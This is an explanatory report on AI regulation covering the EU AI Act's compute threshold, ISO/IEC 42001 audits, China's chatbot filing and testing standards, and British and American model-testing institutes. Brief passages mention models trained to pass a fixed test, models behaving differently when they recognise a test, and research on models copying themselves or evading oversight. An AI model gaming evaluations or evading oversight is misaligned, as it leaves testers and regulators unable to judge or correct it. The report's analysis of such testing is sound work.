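All providers of such models must prepare technical documentation for the authorities and give the companies that build on the model the information they need. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace-safety agency, lists a separate annex for each set of documents. Providers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models under a free and open licence are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses a *systemic risk*. If the CV tool is built on someone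 else's model, its seller remains responsible for the tool and depends on the model provider's documentation to meet its own duties.

A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU's economy and society. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests meant to provoke dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. A 2025 code of practice sets out these duties in more detail. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance, and the Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw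 a model.

A developer can estimate the figure for a standard language model as about 6 × N × T operations, where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training run. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. A model twice the size, trained on the same text, takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold.

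The legislators wanted a trigger that would work before a model's release. A developer knows its planned compute before training starts and can document it afterwards, whereas capability tests require an existing model and their results depend on how testers prompt it. Compute had also been a fair guide to capability, because successive models had improved as developers used more of it. Since compute is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

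The threshold measures the computation used in training, which is an imperfect guide to danger. Better training methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations. A small model can learn from the outputs of a large one, and some models gain ability by working longer on each question after training. The Act partly allows for this. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as test results and the number of business users, and can change the threshold itself. These decisions require officials who can judge a model's capabilities, which the threshold was partly meant to make unnecessary.

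Unlike China's public-opinion test, the threshold also covers a powerful model with few users, though usually only once the provider has placed it on the market. The Act's preamble excludes a developer's own model if it serves only internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

### ISO/IEC 42001

On 18 December 2023, nine days after the EU's negotiators reached their agreement, ISO and IEC published the first international management-system standard for AI. The standard (ISO/IEC, 2023) is voluntary and open to any organisation that provides or uses AI. *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from the national standards body Danish Standards, describes the standard as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

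The method is the *plan-do-check-act* cycle, long familiar from standards for quality and information security. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which the seller of the CV tool could apply as follows:

| Stage | Clauses | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4 Context, 5 Leadership, 6 Planning, 7 Support | Decides which activities the system covers, adopts an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, sets objectives, assigns staff |
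| Do | 8 Operation | Carries out the planned measures and repeats the assessments |
| Check | 9 Performance evaluation | Measures results, runs internal audits, reports to top management |
| Act | 10 Improvement | Corrects failures and removes their causes |

Annex A lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, the system's life cycle, suppliers and information for users. A company does not have to adopt them all, but it must justify each inclusion or exclusion in a *statement of applicability*. It may also add controls of its own. The definition of "control" includes a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

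ISO does not certify companies itself. A company hires a certification body, whose auditors usually review its documents and then visit to check whether staff follow them, by interviewing people and sampling records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits. Genesys' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a software company's page about its own certification, describes the certification as demonstrating that the company applies the standard's principles and controls "to ensure responsible development and use of AI systems". An audit can establish that the company applies the controls, but this does not by itself establish that they have ensured responsible use.

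Suppose the seller of the CV tool seeks a certificate. Its risk assessment identifies discrimination as a risk, and it chooses to control this by comparing men's and women's scores every quarter. The company runs the comparisons on time and managers review the results. When a difference appears in spring, the engineers fix it and record the cause. The auditor finds every record in order and issues the certificate. Meanwhile the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment history, many of whom had been ill, and nobody has compared scores by disability. The tool still discriminates, even though the company has been honest and methodical. An expert auditor might have noticed the omission, but the audit covered only the management system and did not include testing the tool.

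The company could also have left the CV tool out of its management system. Clause 4.3 lets an organisation set that system's boundaries, so a certificate may cover the customer-service software but not the hiring product. A buyer has to check the certificate's scope to see which products it covers.

The certificate is still useful to a buyer. A laboratory test covers one version of a product on one day, while a working management system gives some assurance that the company will notice and act on later problems. The standard also requires the company to assess effects on individuals and society, not only on the business. A company without any such process could have sold the same CV tool and never found even the gap between men and women.

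The provider's self-check under the AI Act could miss the same fault, because the same staff would probably carry it out with the same assumptions. But Articles 10 and 15 set requirements for the tool itself, so an authority that learns of the discrimination can order a correction or take the product off the market even if every procedure was in order, whereas a certification body can only suspend or withdraw a certificate.

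The certificate alone does not prove that a company meets Article 17 either. ISO/IEC defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", good or bad, on results the organisation sets for itself, whereas the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A Slovenian edition of the standard, published by SIST (2026), the country's standards institute, carries the prefix "EN", which marks a European standard. The prefix alone gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the standard must also be cited in the Official Journal.

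## 2023 to 2025: China requires chatbots to be tested and filed before launch

Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, but only invited users could try it. The CAC published its draft rules for generative AI on 11 April, about two months before the European Parliament settled its position on the AI Act, and took comments until 10 May. Seven agencies adopted the final text, the Interim Measures, on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August.

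### From the draft to the final measures

The draft, in the English text of DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), required generated content to be "true and accurate". A language model produces likely sequences of words and sometimes states falsehoods, so no company could have guaranteed this. The final text, in AGORA's version, requires only effective measures to improve accuracy. Several other duties also became lighter:

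| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Illegal output | Filter it and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop and remove it, correct the model, and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline for the retraining |
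| Users' identity | Providers must require real identities | No such article |
| Profiling | Providers may not profile users from what they type | No such ban, but providers may not collect unnecessary personal information |
| Assessment and filing | Every generative AI service for the public | Only services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines where other laws set no penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

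Some of these concessions were smaller than they look. The deep synthesis provisions still required many of the same services to check users' identities. Providers also remained responsible as producers of the content their models generate, and the final text added a duty to report illegal output to the authorities.

The final text also changed the timing. Article 6 of the draft required a provider to submit a security assessment to the CAC before offering a service to the public. Article 17 of the final measures sets no deadline, and the algorithm provisions it refers to allow ten working days after launch. Regulators have nevertheless treated filing as a condition of launch. Filing before launch, the most important feature of the Chinese system, therefore depends on how officials apply Article 17, whose wording would also permit a lighter procedure.

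The evidence on who obtained the changes is mostly indirect. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls the softer wording "likely" a result of consultation with industry, and cites the three-month retraining deadline as a burden that was dropped. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, note that companies and legal experts commented publicly on the draft. The change in signatories also suggests industry influence. The CAC issued the draft alone, but the final text was also signed by the economic planning agency, the science ministry and MIIT, which all have an interest in the industry's growth. The CAC did not publish the comments it received, so outsiders cannot match a company's request to a deleted clause.

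Companies' influence on the technical standard is easier to document. AI companies helped draft both GB/T 45654 and its forerunner, TC260-003, the standards committee's first detailed test for chatbots. The companies that worked on TC260-003 included Baichuan, Zhipu AI and SenseTime, according to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised on Chinese AI regulation, also helped draft both documents.

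### Models that the public never uses

In DigiChina's translation, Article 2 of the draft covers the research, development and use of generative AI products as well as services to the public. The Chinese sentence can also be read more narrowly, as covering companies that develop or use such products to serve the public. The final text adopted the narrow reading and exempts companies, universities, research institutes, industry associations and other bodies that develop and use generative AI but have not offered it to the public in mainland China.

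Because of the exemption, none of the measures' duties apply to a model that only a company's own engineers use. The company need not file under Article 17 or report illegal output under Article 14, and inspectors cannot use Article 19 to ask about the model. A model offered only to customers abroad is exempt for the same reason. It is less clear whether the measures cover a service sold only to Chinese businesses, because the text does not define "the public".

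The duties start when the company opens the model to the public. The test covers only the public version, which may be weaker than the one the engineers use.

The exemption is reasonable in a rule about what people read, because the public doesn't see an internal model's output. It also spares university researchers a procedure designed for consumer products. But it is less suitable for risks that come from a model's abilities. A model that can find software flaws has that ability before launch, and a thief or careless employee could use it without any public release.

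### How a service gets its number

Chinese regulators run two procedures for generative AI. A company that offers a model of its own *files* it, and the national CAC has the last word. A company whose app directly calls a model that someone else has filed only *registers* the app with the local CAC office. Filing works as follows:

1. **Application.** The provider applies through the CAC office of its province. This is separate from the older algorithm register, which the central CAC runs. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the combination a "dual filing" requirement.
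2. **Documents.** The file normally contains an application form, a safety assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for data annotators, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. **The provider's own test.** The provider, or an outside agency it hires, checks the service against every provision of the standard. It marks each one "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaches evidence. If the provider does the work itself, its legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the legal part must all sign the report.
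4. **The regulator's test.** Officials question the model themselves. The Financial Times (2024), in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, reported that staff from the CAC's local offices put batches of questions to companies' models, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping, and also reviewed training data.
5. **Approval.** The national CAC completes the filing and the service receives a number.
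6. **Public listing.** The CAC publishes the new entries, every two months in the second half of 2026, and some provinces publish lists of their own. The provider must show the model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.
7. **Updates.** The provider must repeat its safety assessment after important changes to the model, and a wider use may need a new approval. In November 2026 the filing for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, was extended from its earlier scope to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

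Missing a requirement in TC260-003 does not automatically end an application. The provider can show that another measure achieves the same effect, or describe how it plans to comply later. The assessment report then concludes that the service "partially" meets the requirements. The document does not specify how regulators should treat such a report, which leaves officials considerable discretion.

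The CAC publishes no figures on how long approval takes. The first services, including Ernie Bot, opened to the public on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the measures took effect, but their providers had been preparing for months. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons. The staff asked other companies for advice, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months in all. This is one company's account from the early period and may not be typical.

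Registration relies on the test of the underlying model. If a travel agency adds a filed chatbot to its app, the local office can treat the model as already checked. But the agency may add its own instructions, documents and search results, which can change the answers and were not covered by the original test. A company that retrains a filed model moves further from what regulators tested, and would have difficulty arguing that its app simply calls the filed model.

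TC260-003 required anyone building on a third party's model to choose a filed one. The main text of GB/T 45654 drops this clause, but the practical effect is limited because the CAC still registers only apps that call filed models. A developer therefore cannot register a public app in China that runs on an unfiled foreign model.

### The numbers in the standard

TC260 released TC260-003 in February 2024. It lists 31 risks in five groups: eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as copyright infringement, seven violations of personal rights such as privacy, and two kinds of inaccurate or unhelpful answer in sensitive fields such as medicine. GB/T 45654 keeps the list and nearly all the numbers:

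| Test | TC260-003 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Reject it if more than 5% of content is illegal or "unhealthy" | Same |
| Training data, manual check | At least 4,000 items, 96% clean | Same, for each type of data such as text or images |
| Training data, automated check | At least 10% of all data, 98% clean | Same, for each type of data |
| Bank of risk questions | At least 2,000, updated monthly | Same, covering every language and type of output offered |
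| Model's answers | At least 1,000 questions, 90% clean, in each of three checks: manual, keyword and classifier | 90% clean; at least 1,000 questions in a manual check and 1,000 in an automated one |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 drawn, 95% refused | Same |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 drawn, no more than 5% refused | Same |

More importantly, GB/T 45654 changes the status of these figures. TC260-003 required the sample sizes and refusal rates in its main text, but only recommended the size of the question bank. GB/T 45654 keeps the 5 percent limit for data sources and the 90 percent pass mark in its main text, and puts the rest in an appendix "for reference". An assessor who uses the appendix must still get every listed result before declaring the model compliant, but a provider has more room to argue for another method.

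GB/T 45654 also lets providers set some limits themselves. Under TC260-003, a provider had to take action such as suspending service when a user entered illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day. The new standard lets the provider choose the number. It is stricter in other places, such as for models that run on a phone. These must carry a safety module that reviews output and keeps logs even when the phone is offline, and must receive new keyword lists when it reconnects.

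Under these percentages, a collection of one billion documents could pass the automated check with up to 20 million documents that the check would flag. Both texts require the provider to filter all its data before training, so the check measures what the filter missed.

The two refusal tests are designed to work against each other. A model that refused every political question would pass the first and fail the second, because the questions it must answer include some on China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs". The developer therefore needs a model that discusses these subjects without giving answers that fall under any of the 31 risks.

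### What 1,000 questions can find

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000, and a tester asks it 1,000 questions. The chance that the tester sees no dangerous answers is 0.9999^1000, or about 90.5 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the tester would need to ask about 30,000 questions. If the service gives a million answers a day and the same rate holds, about 100 of them will be dangerous.

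A common failure is much easier to find. If a model fails on average once in 100 questions, a 1,000-question test has about a 0.004 percent chance of missing the failure. The sample is also large enough to estimate the overall rate of clean answers. A model whose true rate is 88 percent would reach the 90 percent mark only about 3 percent of the time, while one at 92 percent would fall short about 1 percent of the time. The test can reliably separate a poorly trained model from an adequate one, and a provider can use it to detect when an update has made a model worse.

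A model can still score well on average while failing every question in one category. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain only 50 on a particular kind of discrimination, so a sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that answered all 25 badly and the rest acceptably would score 97.5 percent. The pass mark also gives no extra weight to serious failures, so an answer that reveals a private address counts the same as one that repeats a stereotype about an occupation.

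These calculations assume that the test questions resemble what users ask, but the bank consists of questions chosen to provoke bad answers. Known problems are therefore more likely to appear in testing than in ordinary conversation. A larger sample from the same bank would not help find problems that nobody thought of. For example, a bank of single direct questions will miss a model that reveals dangerous information only after twenty friendly messages, or only when a user writes in code.

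Providers can also train their models for the test. GB/T 45654 gives as an example of good practice using a bank of risk questions to improve the model and then retesting it. This is a sensible way to fix faults, but if the same questions appear in the final test, a good score may show only that the model has learned the answers. The regulator can help check for this with its own questions, provided companies have not seen them.

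Neither version tests what a model can do when someone tries to use it for harm. TC260-003 included a request that providers pay attention to longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or help to create biological weapons, but no test for them. The main text of GB/T 45654 omits the request. A question about malware could still enter the test under a general heading such as content that endangers national security, but the tester would record only whether the model gave a prohibited answer, not how much it could help a determined attacker.

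### How many services have passed

The number of approved services has grown quickly:

| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 538 | not given |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The latest figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures come, in table order, from China Daily, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

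The CAC approved between 120 and 133 new services in each two-month period from May to October 2026, or about two a day. Registrations grew faster, with local offices registering 224 apps in September and October, compared with 330 in all of 2025. This would be expected as companies switch from building their own models to using existing ones. A growing share of the market therefore depends on tests that regulators ran on another company's product.

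New kinds of product are going through the same procedure. The September and October approvals included three services that run on mobile phones and one that imitates a human companion.

These totals show that the procedure can handle many applications, but not how strict it is, because the CAC does not publish how many applicants it rejected, how many withdrew or how many had to change their models before being accepted.

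### What the models refuse to discuss

Studies of the models provide some evidence about the effect on political speech. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models developed in China (from Baichuan, Zhipu AI, Baidu and DeepSeek) and five developed elsewhere (versions of OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama). DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's 32 percent, while the GPT and Llama models each refused less than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies were shorter and contained more errors.

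One possible explanation is that the models were trained on text from China's already censored internet. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the questions in English as well as Chinese, since English training data should contain a wider range of views. Even in English, the Chinese models censored more than the others, which suggests that developers also shaped the answers deliberately.

Some of these refusals come from the models themselves, not only from filters on a company's website. In *R1dacted*, Naseh and colleagues (2025) collected prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model refused and other models answered, and found that the released model refused them too. Because they selected for refusals, their collection shows which subjects R1 avoids but not how often it refuses overall. The finding fits the standard, which applies its 90 percent mark to unprocessed answers, so a provider cannot pass by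 placing a keyword filter in front of an uncensored model. People abroad who download the open-weight model also get these refusals.

A model with a refusal rate of 36 percent could still meet the standard's 5 percent limit on unnecessary refusals, because the limit applies only to the bank of questions the model should answer, and the provider chooses those questions. A question about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown would probably go into the other bank, where a refusal counts as a success.

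The evidence does not isolate the effect of filing. Older censorship laws already gave Chinese companies reasons to avoid these subjects, whether or not anyone tested their models. Pan and Xu compared models from different countries at roughly one time, but measuring the effect of filing would require comparable versions of a model from before and after its provider went through the procedure. The Hangzhou company's account of adjusting its model until it passed shows that the procedure can change a model, but not by how much.

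### A content filter or a working safety check

Human rights groups see the system mainly as an extension of censorship. Human Rights in China argues in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that the government now builds political requirements into the design and operation of AI systems. The Carnegie Endowment similarly describes information control as a central goal of all three of China's early sets of AI rules, though one of several. Zou and Zhang write that the measures focus on risks to the safety and security of content.

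The numbers in the standard support part of this criticism. Only eight of the 31 risks are in the "core socialist values" group, and many American companies also test for some of those, such as the promotion of terrorism. But the bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the eight and on each kind of discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 400, or 35 percent, are on "core socialist values". The provider can choose the subjects of the bank's remaining 870 questions.

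Defenders of the system can point out that most of the categories protect users and other individuals from harm. Testers who follow the standard look for leaked personal data, defamation, copyright infringement and bad medical information, and check that the model doesn't refuse ordinary questions. Companies must also record where their data came from and name people responsible for the results. In 2023, few governments had any comparable check on chatbots before release. The CAC had one running within months, and it has since handled more than 1,200 services.

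Both sides describe the system accurately. The procedure works as a check before release, in that a company has to submit evidence, let officials test its model and wait for a decision. But almost all of its checks concern the text, images or sound that a model produces in answer to a single request. These checks cover more than politics, but they leave out what a model could help an expert do and what it might do when it controls other software.

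Regulators could add questions about weapons or cyberattacks to the existing question bank fairly easily. They would also need specialists to judge the answers, and tests in which people try to carry out harmful tasks with the model's help. The procedure would need a trigger other than public release, because a company can avoid it by keeping its most capable model from the public. The Chinese government took up plans for separate frontier-model tests in 2026, after other countries had begun to build institutes to run such tests.

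## 2023 to early 2026: Testing institutes and voluntary company commitments

When China began to test chatbots in the summer of 2023, Britain and the United States had no comparable procedure and few officials able to run one. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology minister, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Her government and the Biden administration responded by hiring people to test advanced models and postponed most legislation.

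### Why testing came before law

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that governments could not regulate AI well until they understood it better. Most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge. To judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and governments classify much of that information.

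Legislation was also hard to write because a law on dangerous models has to define them, and in 2023 nobody had a reliable way to measure the danger. The EU's legislators used training compute as a proxy.

The weakness of the British plan was that it gave no sign of when the government would know enough to legislate. Three years later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

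Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023 at Britain's summit on the most advanced models, held at Bletchley Park in England. Britain invited China despite considerable controversy, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). China, the United States, the EU, Britain and 25 other countries signed a declaration warning that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but placing no duties on companies.

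### The British and American institutes

The British institute grew out of a taskforce the government launched earlier in 2023. Its founding paper gave it three functions: to test advanced models, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between governments, companies and researchers. The paper also stated that the institute "is not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to a note in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It still studies loss of control, including whether models can copy themselves or evade oversight.

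The American institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. An executive order that President Biden had signed in October 2023 then also required developers to report very large training runs, above 10^26 operations, and the results of their own safety tests to the government. President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, which left federal testing entirely dependent on companies' consent.

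In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directed it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI also had to assess foreign AI systems for backdoors and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The last task fits poorly with the others, because CAISI is supposed to judge American companies' products impartially while arguing against foreign rules for those companies.

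The centre changed its name again in 2026. The table gives the position in late 2026:

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Main subjects of tests | Misuse for cyberattacks and weapons, safeguards, loss of control, influence on people | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; security of foreign models |
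| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. The American centre's budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, although most of the companies it tests are American. The White House forced out one director, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April 2026 over his previous work at Anthropic, Asia Society reports. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In June 2026, the science committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill that would give the centre a legal basis, according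 to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Besides CAISSI, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. Asia Society considers the Energy Department and the NNSA the only parts of the US government that have run classified evaluations of frontier models on an ongoing basis.

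### How a test before release works

Neither institute can demand a model, so testing depends on an agreement in which the company grants access for a limited period before launch. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need such versions to learn whether a model could write an attack program, because a refusal shows only that its refusal training worked on that request. They need to know this because an attacker may find a way around the refusals or steal the model.

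The testers then give the model tasks and compare its results with those of earlier models. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release on 5 December. The American tests included 40 public cybersecurity challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a flaw in a computer system. The o1 model solved 45 percent of them, and the best comparison model solved 35 percent. The difference of four challenges was weak evidence of a jump in ability, though o1 also solved three cryptography problems that none of the other models solved.

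Test results can show that a model has an ability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. A model may fail because testers gave it poor instructions, unsuitable tools or too little time. The British founding paper called this the "evaluation-capability gap" and warned that tests might not reveal the limits of what a model can do. A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. British researchers are studying this problem, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

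Finally, the institute reports to the developer. NIST states that OpenAI received the findings on o1 before the model's public release. The developer then decides how to respond, and can retrain the model, add filters, restrict who may use it, delay the launch or release it unchanged.

Voluntary testing works well when the company and the testers want the same thing. A developer has every reason to fix a gap in its safeguards that it didn't know about, and AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It is harder when a model has a dangerous ability that would take months to make safe and competitors are about to release their own models, because a testing institute can only advise. A government that wants to restrict such a model has to use other powers. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department used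 export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, out of concern that hostile users could get around its safeguards.

### Companies set their own thresholds

In September 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Anthropic published a policy built on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability set in advance at which a company must have stronger protections. One of Anthropic's thresholds covered models that could substantially help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Before releasing such a model, the company would need better security against theft and better filters against misuse, and it would pause if it could not put them in place. OpenAI adopted a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

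The policies had some practical effect. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its testing had not ruled out that the model had crossed the biological threshold. The company applied its stricter protections because its policy required caution when there was doubt.

Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among them. Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined at the Paris summit in February 2025. Each company chooses its own thresholds, judges for itself whether a model has reached them, and faces no penalty if it breaks its promises.

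A new version of Anthropic's safety policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the strongest part of the earlier one, a commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It also cited the lack of government action and the difficulty of telling from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

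The argument about competitors is serious, because a pause by one company would not remove the danger from the others' models, but every company can make the same argument. If each will stop only when its rivals are far behind, no company in a close race will stop, and that is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. OpenAI had moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such promises need someone outside the companies who can enforce them on all of them.

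### China's counterparts

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body that works under MIIT's guidance. The companies agreed to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them as a hostile user would, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about their models, and support research on frontier safety. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these do not ask companies to set thresholds or to give up a model that they cannot make safe. Singer and colleagues still see the commitments as a sign that ideas from the summits had spread within China in a form that suited its institutions.

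The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) followed in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit. Its founders had been working towards it since the first institutes opened. Interest became public at a Beijing conference in June 2024, and a month later the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of a system for AI safety supervision. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some put up websites that claimed the title. CnAISDA avoided the choice by bringing existing bodies into one network:

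- Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number CnAISDA uses;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both research centres;
- CAICT, MIIT's research academy, which runs its own safety benchmark for models;
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, another MIIT body, which works mainly on industrial policy.

Its best-known figures are Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Yao has warned publicly that advanced AI could eliminate humanity. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support", but the association's exact relation to the state is unclear. Singer and colleagues suggest that the NDRC, the economic planning agency, may have backed it.

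CnAISDA bears only a limited resemblance to the British and American institutes, though Fu has described it as China's equivalent. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Some members tested models, but the association did not. It mainly represented China in international discussions, and in its launch document it called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic risks. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

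A foreign institute can therefore discuss testing methods with CnAISDA, which is useful when its government and China's distrust each other. But CnAISDA cannot promise that a Chinese company will allow a test, and it has no test results of its own to exchange.

### How companies score against their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments that the companies had made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onwards. They wrote a scoring guide for each commitment and gave points only for conduct that a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero on that commitment.

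A company that scored zero here may have protected its weights badly, or it may have protected them well and published nothing about it. The scores are better evidence about openness than about security, though a promise is less useful to outsiders if they cannot check it.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the policies that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent, so the policies share some gaps. The scores measure the quality of the written policies, not whether companies follow them.

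The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favours strict controls on advanced AI, asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies' wider safety practices for its *AI Safety Index* in late 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, DeepSeek a D and Alibaba a D-. The grades depend partly on the panel's judgement and on what companies chose to disclose.

Companies that break their voluntary commitments have so far faced little beyond bad publicity. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published the safety information that usually accompanies a launch. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaching the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and no official body was responsible for deciding whether it had.

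### What testing can achieve without a power to block

Voluntary access can be withdrawn, and in 2026 Britain came close to losing it. In September Politico reported, citing anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. AISI confirmed in a letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

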